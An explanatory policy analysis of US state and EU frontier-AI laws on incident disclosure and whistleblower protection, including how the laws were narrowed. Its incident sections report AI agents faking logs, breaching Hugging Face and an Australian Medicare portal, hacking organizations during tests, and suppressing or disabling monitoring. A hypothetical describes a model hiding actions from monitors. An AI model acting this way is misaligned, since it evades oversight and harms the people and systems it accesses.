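| Late August | The agents had coordinated and faked some of their logs | METR and Redwood Research, with access from OpenAI | No |
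| November 16 | OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | The attorney general, in a lawsuit | No |

Hugging Face found the breach and announced it before OpenAI said anything. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If Hugging Face had missed the breach or kept quiet, the public might have waited much longer to learn about it.

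OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. That would have met California's 15-day deadline, had it applied, but might have missed New York's 72-hour deadline, depending on when OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The voluntary announcement gave the public more information than California's short form would have required OpenAI to give the state.

OpenAI decided how much outsiders could investigate. Mission Local reports that the company gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, access covering 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem, so readers could learn a lot about the agents from their report but rather little about the company.

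Government officials had some information that the public didn't. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It isn't clear what OpenAI told them or whether any law required it to.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that older laws cover some of what the frontier AI acts miss. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was still privately held in July. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. In July it was unclear whether the agents had taken any of Hugging Face's customer data. If they had, those laws might have required a notice about the data, but probably not an account of how OpenAI had supervised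 its models.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reported this to the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, while attention was already on the case. After learning about the Medicare access, it took at least twice as long to tell the Australian government. Government health data is sensitive, and a government can't check for damage from an intrusion it doesn't know about. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay, such as needing time to work out what the agents had done.

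None of the American frontier AI laws clearly required the report to Australia. The access caused no known death or injury, so California's act would have covered it only as a case of deception. Even then, OpenAI would normally have had to report it to Cal OES, which could have kept the report confidential and had no duty to pass it on to another country's government. Data-breach laws generally require the organization that holds the data to give notice, and here that was the Australian government. OpenAI's report therefore appears to have been voluntary, at least under these laws.

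On September 16, six days after that report, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes the company's promise to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise sets a much lower threshold for disclosure than California's act does, but no frontier AI law required OpenAI to make it. California could enforce the promise most easily if OpenAI added it to its safety framework, which the company has to follow. Otherwise, the state would probably have to argue that the promise was misleading.

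### Late disclosures and the attorney general's subpoena

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had incidents to disclose. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed unauthorized access by its agents. Reuters found that AI companies had often announced such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. In September, Reuters also connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, California's reporting rules didn't cover these incidents either.

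In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may have been closer to a reportable incident than the Hugging Face breach was. If the agents actually did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exception for evaluations. It would still have to judge whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, it would have 15 days from the discovery to file a confidential report. The public can't request such a report or find out from the records office whether OpenAI filed one.

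L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. A subpoena lets the state ask its own questions, whereas a company filing an incident report mostly chooses what to say. But a company can still resist a subpoena. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

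OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet decided who is right. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI owed Cal OES an incident report.

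The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Some of those cases may have been minor, and most may have fallen outside California's four categories of reportable incidents, so OpenAI did not necessarily break the reporting rules each time. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act. The first annual report from Cal OES may include the number of incident reports the office has reviewed, but it won't include the names of the companies that sent them.

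## How do the whistleblower laws work?

Companies write their own incident reports and risk summaries, so an official who suspects an omission needs another source. Employees are the obvious source, but they may fear losing their jobs. How much the whistleblower laws help depends on whom they protect and which disclosures they cover.

### One report in California

California's whistleblower rules for frontier AI are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added. In the earlier example, a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model, already in use inside the company, has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software. Suppose her manager now tells her to leave this out of the summary the company is about to send to Cal OES.

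The new rules protect only covered employees. Someone whose job is to test models for deception should qualify. It is less clear whether the rules cover an engineer who trains models and notices deception by accident, or a tester who moved to the product team last month. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the definition includes work on any general-purpose model at a frontier developer, so someone who guards the weights of an older, smaller model could also qualify.

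The company must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can post notices in the workplace and give new and remote staff equivalent notice, or it can write to each covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgment. The letter would be more useful to the researcher in a dispute, because a company that had sent her one could hardly argue later that she wasn't covered.

A whistleblower doesn't have to be right, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency act or that there is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The danger is harder to show, because she would have to explain how a model that hides its actions could lead to a disaster large enough to meet the act's definition.

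A breach of the act is easier to show, because she doesn't need evidence of danger. If the company's safety framework promises to investigate every attempt to evade monitoring and nobody has investigated this one, the company has broken its own framework and therefore the act. A summary that misled Cal OES might also be a breach.

She may take her information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, outside researchers and state lawmakers. It also leaves out Cal OES, even though that office accepts incident reports from the public and is about to receive the misleading summary. California's general whistleblower law should protect her if she sent Cal OES evidence of a breach, but probably not if she could only point to a danger.

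### What the attorney general does with it

The researcher can phone the whistleblower hotline that the attorney general already runs. According to the *Whistleblower Posting Notice* that Foothill College in California displays for its staff, the attorney general refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The hotline keeps the caller's identity confidential, according to the legal website Legalfina.

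SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to investigate a researcher's report or reply to it. The attorney general's office may share the report with the same officials who can receive incident reports, after considering the same risks. It doesn't have to consider the risk to the researcher's confidentiality.

From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the employee reports the office has reviewed, similar to Cal OES's report on incidents. It must protect employees' confidentiality, but it should still show whether anyone is using the law.

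### The channel inside the company

If the researcher would rather not go to the state, she can use her employer's anonymous internal channel. The test for using it is looser, because she only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response, so it needs a way to contact her without knowing her name.

The monthly updates are probably the most useful part. They help the whistleblower judge how the company is responding, and she can go to the attorney general at any time, even if the internal process hasn't finished. The quarterly reports to officers and directors also make it harder for one manager to suppress a warning, and for directors to claim later that they never heard it.

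An anonymous channel may not conceal who made a report. If only four people had access to the logs, for example, their manager could probably guess which of them wrote it. That employee's protection against retaliation would then depend on the stricter test of reasonable cause. An employee whose fear was honest but unreasonable could therefore use the channel as the act intends and still have no protection under the act if the company identified her.

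The company doesn't have to forward employees' reports to the state. But if a report reveals a critical safety incident, the company has presumably discovered that incident and has 15 days from then to tell Cal OES.

### If the company fires her

Suppose the researcher phones the attorney general in March and the company dismisses her in May, citing a reorganization. She can sue. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it needn't have been the main reason. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than hers, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

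A company might succeed if it can produce a plan dated January to close her whole team, but it would have a much harder time if it dismissed only her, after years of good reviews.

Lawsuits are slow, so the act also lets her ask a court for a temporary order, such as one that stops her dismissal while the case goes on. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

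The state's penalties of up to $1 million cover the duties to publish and report, not retaliation, which is in a different part of the act. A company that fires a whistleblower or never sets up an internal channel therefore mainly risks a lawsuit from its staff.

### What other employees in California get

Most people at an AI company don't have jobs that make them covered employees. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still protects them, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report breaches of the transparency act. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university, explains that section 1102.5 protects any private or public sector employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking a state or federal law.

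Legalfina's text shows that the burden of proof in a retaliation suit is the same as for covered employees. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. The statute in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* also bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from making protected reports. SB 53 extends this ban to contracts for covered employees, which should make it harder for a developer to silence them with a confidentiality agreement.

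The main differences are what people can report and whether they can report it anonymously inside the company. The table shows what sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 give each group.

| Type of report | Covered employee | Other employee |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of the transparency act, to the attorney general | Protected | Protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to the attorney general | Protected | Not protected |
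| An anonymous report inside a large developer | The company must provide a channel | The company may exclude them |
| A report to the press | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer to release a dangerous model, even one that helps with chemical weapons, if the developer's framework allows it. A covered employee could report that danger to the attorney general. An engineer on the training team who did the same would have to point to another law the company had broken to be protected.

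### Connecticut

Connecticut's rules, in section 2 of Public Act 26-15, borrow heavily from California's. The definition of a covered employee is almost the same, and so are the rules on notices and on quarterly reports to directors.

The anonymous internal channel in the Connecticut General Assembly's text is somewhat weaker than California's. The company must give the employee "reasonable updates", while California requires monthly ones, and the employee may use the channel only to report a danger from catastrophic risk.

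Connecticut's act doesn't require any employee report to reach the state. Reports made through the internal channel go to the company, and nobody has to forward them, count them or tell the attorney general that they exist. Connecticut also doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents, so an internal report can't trigger a filing as it might in California.

An employee can tell the state under section 31-51m, the older whistleblower law that the act refers to. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, the report can be spoken or written, and the employee loses protection only if she knows the report is false. But she has to suspect that something is illegal. A safety researcher in Connecticut who thinks a model is dangerous, but can't name a law her employer has broken, has no clear protection if she goes to the state.

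The researcher might try to rely on a breach of California's act, since section 31-51m covers violations of "any state or federal law", which a court could read to include other states' laws. But she would still have to report to a Connecticut or federal agency, and none of those enforces California's act.

Another gap is that the new protections ban only rules, policies and contracts that permit retaliation. They clearly bar a developer from having a policy of punishing people who go to a state agency, but it is less clear whether they apply when a manager simply fires someone. If the employee had reported suspected lawbreaking to an agency, section 31-51m bans the firing itself. If she had only warned her manager about a catastrophic risk, the attorney general might have to argue that the firing reflected an unwritten policy. California's wording is similar, but its section also sets out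 how employees can sue over retaliation, which mostly removes the doubt.

A developer that breaks Connecticut's rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. That is 0.0002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a thousandth of California's maximum for a publication breach. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to change its conduct, and can recover the costs of the investigation and lawsuit if the state wins. The court order and these costs are likely to worry a company more than the fine.

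Section 2 doesn't itself give employees a right to sue, but section 31-51m lets an employee sue for her job, back pay and benefits. She must first use any available administrative remedies, and she normally has only 90 days to sue. The court may award legal fees to whichever side wins, so an employee with a doubtful case risks having to pay her former employer's legal fees.

### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is in some ways broader than California's new rules. It covers former employees and contractors, and it lets people report a danger that breaks no law and isn't catastrophic, whether or not safety is part of their job. For example, a contractor who reasonably believed that a model would lead to forty deaths could report the danger under New York's law. That danger would be too small to qualify under California's new rules, even if a covered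 employee reported it.

The list of who may receive a report is also broader. The New York State Senate's text defines a "public body" to include Congress, state legislatures, courts, police and government agencies at every level, and their members and employees. As in California, the press isn't on the list. The law also protects someone who refuses to take part in the activity, such as a researcher who won't sign a misleading summary.

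But unlike California's rules, section 740 requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, before going to a public body. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The researcher whose manager told her to leave out the finding could rely on the last exception. Someone with a less obstructive manager would have to tell the manager first and might lose any chance of staying anonymous.

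An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate her and to pay lost wages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was willful, malicious or wanton. Employers can defend themselves by showing that they acted for other reasons, and under the section they don't have to meet California's higher standard of proof.

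Section 740 therefore fills much of the gap that the RAISE Act left, but it doesn't expressly ban contracts that forbid employees to report. A researcher who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement might win a retaliation suit in New York, but she would be less certain of her protection before speaking than a researcher in California.

### The European Union

The European Union has the broadest protection. Its Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that this protection began on August 2, 2026, and that people who reported AI Act breaches before then were protected only if their report also concerned another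 covered area, such as product safety or privacy.

The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work:

- employees, former employees and job applicants;
- contractors, subcontractors and suppliers;
- shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees;
- colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report.

These people may report inside the organization or go straight to the authorities. They may also go public if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action, normally within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or achieve little. None of the three American states' laws described here offers comparable protection to someone who goes to a newspaper.

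In court, the employee only has to show that she made a report and suffered some harm, such as a demotion. The law then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds. In California, she must first show a link between the report and the harm. Employers can't use a contract to take these rights away, even one that sends future disputes to private arbitration.

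The Directive, however, protects a report about a danger only if the danger also violates the AI Act or another covered law, or at least defeats that law's purpose. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for people working in AI, think it is unclear whether risks arising only from a model's use inside the company would qualify. The researcher with the unreleased model is in this situation, so California's law may protect her more reliably than the Directive, even though it is narrower overall.

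The protection also depends on national laws. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found several countries' versions deficient in what they covered and how they protected people. They advise potential whistleblowers to get legal advice first.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online reporting channel for people who work with AI companies. They can anonymously send a report and documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pingen writes that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

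The EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel is much better developed than a telephone hotline that refers callers elsewhere. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specializing in AI. AIWI helps insiders at AI companies find legal and other support. It says three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI isn't a neutral judge, because it advised the office on the channel's policies, but it concedes that it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

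The tool opened before the office could act on much of what it received. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, the same day the Directive's protection started.

A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but AIWI warns that she gets no European protection against retaliation unless EU law governs her contract. California's new rules don't protect her either, because the AI Office isn't a federal authority. She would have to rely on the office to keep her identity secret. AIWI notes that the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, might give her some protection if her information showed that the company had misled its shareholders. AIWI hopes the European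 tool will be a model for California's attorney general and for the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed.

### Why the number of protected people matters

One report is enough to bring a danger to light, so the number of people who feel able to report can matter a lot. The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody knows how likely an employee who knows about a danger is to report it.

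Suppose 20 employees know about a danger, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. Each then has a 97% chance of staying silent, so the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.97^20, or about 54%. That leaves about a 46% chance of at least one report. In general, if *n* employees each independently report with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Informed employees | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
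|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 3% | 46% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |

Increasing the number of employees from 5 to 20 has about the same effect here as making each of the 5 more than three times as likely to report. A law can therefore work by protecting more people or protecting them better, and it works best when it does both.

Employees sometimes report without protection, and section 1102.5 still protects those whom California's new rules leave out. Suppose that 5 employees covered by the new rules each have a 3% chance of reporting and 15 others each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one report is then 26%. If extending the same protection to everyone raised the others' chance to 3%, the total would rise to 46%. The gain would be larger, from 14% to 46%, if the 15 others never reported without that protection.

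The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The 20 employees work for the same company, see the same evidence and talk to each other. If the team has convinced itself that the model is safe, all 20 may stay silent for the same reason. If the company fires the first person who complains, the other 19 will notice and may be afraid to speak up.

Some people also wait to come forward until others do. Koivula and Koch describe a service called Psst, where a worker can deposit information in an encrypted "safe" and choose to be contacted only if others raise similar concerns. This may be a sensible precaution for each worker, but it makes one person's decision depend on what colleagues do.

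Having more informed employees raises the chance of a report by less when their decisions are correlated. If staff at half of all companies are too frightened to report anything, while each informed employee at the other half has a 6% chance of reporting, the average chance per employee is still 3%. But the chance of at least one report among 20 informed employees falls from 46% to 35%. In the extreme case, where all 20 either report or stay silent together, it is only 3%, the same as with one employee.

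A larger group could also make each member less likely to act, because everyone can assume that somebody else will. If widening the group from 5 to 20 cut each person's chance of acting from 3% to 1%, the chance that at least one would act would still rise, from 14% to 18%. The case for broad protection still holds despite these doubts, but the gain could be much smaller than in the simple calculation.

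### Did California protect too few people?

*California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) reports that internet freedom advocates consider SB 53 so watered down that it no longer effectively protects whistleblowers in AI companies. An early draft of the bill (LegiPlex, 2025) would have opened the anonymous internal channel to any "employee", but lawmakers later narrowed this to covered employees.

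The critics' best argument is that people outside the safety team also learn of dangers. An engineer who maintains the computing systems may be the first to see an AI agent connecting to a server it shouldn't reach. A lawyer may know what the company cut from a risk summary. Contractors who test models for a developer may know as much as its own staff, but they aren't employees. A company also has a good deal of control over who is covered, because it assigns each person's responsibilities. It could keep its safety team small or move a difficult person off it.

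Defenders of the act can reply that section 1102.5 still protects everyone else, with the same burden of proof. They can add that the staff who assess these risks are the most likely to know about a real danger and describe it accurately, which matters if the attorney general's office has few people who understand AI. A channel open to thousands of employees might fill with ordinary workplace complaints.

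The reply is fairly convincing for breaches of the law. An engineer in any role who learns that the company has ignored its own framework can report it, so the claim that the act no longer effectively protects whistleblowers seems too strong. The reply is weak for legal dangers, and SB 53 leaves many dangers legal because it lets developers write their own safety rules. The worry about weak reports isn't a convincing reason to exclude people, since the act already requires reasonable cause for a report to the attorney general. An engineer with server logs could meet that test as well as a safety researcher.

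## Why did the legislatures choose differently?

The first drafts in California and New York protected contractors as well as employees and required outside audits. California's lawmakers kept a narrower version of the employee protections and dropped the audits, while New York's dropped both. Bill texts and committee analyses explain some of these choices, but much of the bargaining was private, so outsiders can only infer the other reasons.

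### The veto and the working group

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt in California, SB 1047, went much further than the state's current act. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his second bill, also describes the first. Under SB 1047, a state board would have overseen frontier developers, who would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down a dangerous model. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill would also have protected employees who reported breaches. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

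Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. He criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and said it could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also wanted rules based on better evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he didn't object to publishing safety plans or protecting whistleblowers in the long passages of his veto message that the committee quotes.

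Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group, which reported in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) didn't endorse any bill in the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify": developers know their own technology best, so policy should draw on what they disclose, but others need ways to check it.

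The group's main argument for publication was that journalists, academics and campaigners often spot a technology's harms first, partly because governments have few people to look for them. A law that informs only an agency may therefore fail to inform the people most likely to notice something wrong. The group cited a 2024 index that scored developers on how much they disclosed, with developers averaging 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they did to reduce those risks.

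Bommasani and colleagues thought publication would be a small burden on companies, because they already produced much of the information for their own use. They also expected companies to compete on safety once outsiders could compare them. They accepted that some commercially sensitive information might have to go only to the government. California later took roughly this approach to summaries of risk from internal use.

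The group argued for whistleblower protection because companies choose most of what they disclose. In June 2025, a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might not have broken any law, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. The group suggested that lawmakers consider also protecting people who report risks in good faith.

The group was noncommittal about protecting contractors. It wrote that protecting them could make companies more accountable, but that companies might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, which overstates what the group wrote.

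SB 53's findings include a sentence from the group's summary about whistleblower protections and public information-sharing. New York's lawmakers left that sentence out. The group had also listed outside evaluations. So in each state, the findings match what remained in the law.

### Who narrowed SB 53?

SB 53 was originally closer to Connecticut's later act. In March 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it as a slimmed-down version of SB 1047 that would protect whistleblowers and give academics access to computing power. A later California Legislature analysis describes a bill that also required safety protocols and transparency reports, with additions taken from the working group's report. California's lawmakers seem to have started with whistleblower protections and added publication requirements after Newsom's own experts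 had made the case for them.

They then cut the bill back in late August and early September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes since its previous vote included these:

- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Companies would send their assessments of risk from internal use to the state in confidence, as summaries, instead of publishing them.
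- A company needed $500 million in revenue to count as a large developer, up from $100 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update, by regulation, the definition of a covered developer.

The committee wrote that these changes were made "to address opposition concerns", but it didn't say which opponent wanted which change. Its list also leaves out the change that affected the most employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that the September amendments limited the new protections to covered employees, whereas early drafts had protected any employee.

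Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the outlet that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm protected insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi partly agreed with this case for narrower coverage. He worried that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and said his group took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

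Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies. But his office wouldn't say who had asked for particular edits, and Wiener said within a week of the final votes that he couldn't remember many of the details. When the outlet asked for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It is fair to conclude that industry pressure narrowed the protections, but not that any particular company wrote the change.

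After the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group still objected to the whole whistleblower section. They argued that California already had strong whistleblower laws and that one industry shouldn't have its own. They also preferred to protect only reports of illegal acts, because researchers can disagree about what is risky but the law is supposed to be clear. Lawmakers kept the section, including its protection for reports of dangers that break no law, but made concessions to the industry on who could use it.

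Publication requirements were easier to pass, probably because the leading companies were already publishing their frameworks. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would formalize practices it and several competitors already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. That argument could be sound even though a company that already publishes has an interest in making its rivals do the same.

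Evidence can't explain every part of the final bill. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 focused on the biggest models, and the working group had warned against thresholds based on developer size because small companies can build powerful models too. Lawmakers still raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The trade groups pointed out the contradiction, although they were also asking for lighter rules. More likely, lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies the cost and reduce opposition to the bill.

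### New York's three versions

When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he wrote that AI developers needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), only the safety plan and incident disclosure requirements remained in the final law.

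The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025 protected employees who told the developer or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A developer that retaliated could have owed the employee up to $10,000.

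| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employee protections | Yes | No | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

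For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for its frontier models, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $50 million in the first version to $10 million in the second and $1 million in the third.

The RAISE Act lost its employee section late in the legislative process. On May 12, 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* still described the section. The Senate printed a first amended version on June 3, according to FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025). The New York State Senate's second amended version, which the legislature passed that month, doesn't include the section.

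The second amendment to the RAISE Act, shortly before the vote, probably removed the employee section. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote, apparently by mistake, that the Act protected employees and contractors, and cited the New York Assembly's first amended version. The committee also described fines of $10 million and $30 million, which weren't in the bill as introduced. So the first amended version probably had both the new fines and the employee section.

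Bores's office said the whistleblower section was removed because "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it "is already covered in the New York Labor Law", according to MultiState. That claim is fairly well supported. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees Expand in New York*, the state widened its general whistleblower law in January 2022 to cover more kinds of wrongdoing and more people. The removed section would still have added protections by letting employees go to the attorney general without first telling a supervisor and barring developers from preventing them.

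Bores's Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, may have seen the general law as the right place for these protections. Less than three weeks after introducing the RAISE Act, he put his name to the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), which proposed changes to the same whistleblower statute. That would fit Bores's explanation, although it also suggests that Gounardes thought the existing statute was inadequate.

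The labor law has nothing to do with audits, and Bores's explanation doesn't cover them. Cost and industry opposition are plausible reasons for removing them, but neither sponsor seems to have given a reason.

### Hochul and the California text

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers pass a second bill changing it, and Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it entirely, then accepted a compromise and signed it on December 19, 2025. In the New York State Senate's text, the second bill repeals the article that lawmakers had passed in June and replaces it with a new one.

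OpenAI had lobbied Hochul to match California's law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. So had Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The outlet concludes that the bill's sponsors resisted and preserved its stronger accountability and liability provisions. That seems generous, since the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new office to oversee developers, but lost the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and had the maximum fines cut by nine-tenths.

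When New York copied from California's law, it did not bring back the employee protections, though California has them. One reason may be that SB 53 puts its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, apart from its transparency rules, so New York's negotiators could copy the transparency rules alone. The missing sentence in the findings suggests that they left the whistleblower rules out on purpose, presumably because they still believed that the state's labor law was enough.

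### Connecticut's missing publication duty

Connecticut's lawmakers had argued about AI for several years before they passed SB 5 in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* recounts that the previous year's bill, SB 2, passed the state senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because it could hamper innovation. SB 5 replaced SB 2's single framework for high-risk AI with narrower rules on separate subjects, including companion chatbots, layoff notices and whistleblower protections.

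Lamont's threat to veto SB 2 doesn't show what he thought of safety frameworks for frontier models, because that bill was mainly about high-risk uses of AI. His objections may still have kept publication out of SB 5, since a company has to write a safety framework, keep it up to date and follow it, while a whistleblower rule requires little of a company that treats its staff decently.

Elsewhere in the same act, Connecticut's lawmakers required companies that run companion chatbots to post their safety protocols publicly, and social media platforms to make yearly public disclosures. So it is hard to believe they thought publishing a safety document was too much to ask of a company with over $500 million in revenue.

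The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 5 uses the definitions of the frontier AI laws but not the rest of their structure. The Forum doesn't explain why, or say who proposed the whistleblower section. There are two possible explanations, though both are guesses. Lawmakers may have expected developers to publish their frameworks for California anyway, so a Connecticut duty would have added little. Or the section may have been a minor part of a long bill, and nobody wanted to fight over expanding it.

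### Where Illinois's audits came from

Illinois was already considering audits before California passed SB 53, so its lawmakers may not have thought of them as an addition to California's law. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were both considering bills with annual third-party audits. It isn't clear whether the act Illinois passed in 2026 developed from the earlier Illinois bill.

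The audit rules in Illinois's act also closely resemble the ones New York abandoned. The New York State Senate's March 2025 text required a developer to hire an auditor within 90 days of first qualifying as large. The auditor had to assess internal controls, including whether senior staff had the power to ensure compliance, and the developer had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The Illinois act contains all of these requirements in nearly the same form. Either Illinois borrowed from the New York draft, or both borrowed from an older bill such as SB 1047.

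Access to the audit report did change. New York's draft entitled the attorney general to see the unredacted report on request, while Illinois's act entitles officials only to a redacted copy. That could have been a concession to developers, but Illinois lawmakers don't appear to have explained the change.

Their reasons for requiring audits can also only be inferred. The working group had given good reasons for audits, namely that developers can disclose only what they know and that an outside assessor has less reason to play down a problem. Timing probably helped too. By July 2026, large developers had been following California's law for half a year, so copying it would have changed little, and audits were its most obvious omission. MultiState had predicted in January that safety advocates would push for audits.

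### Which explanations fit?

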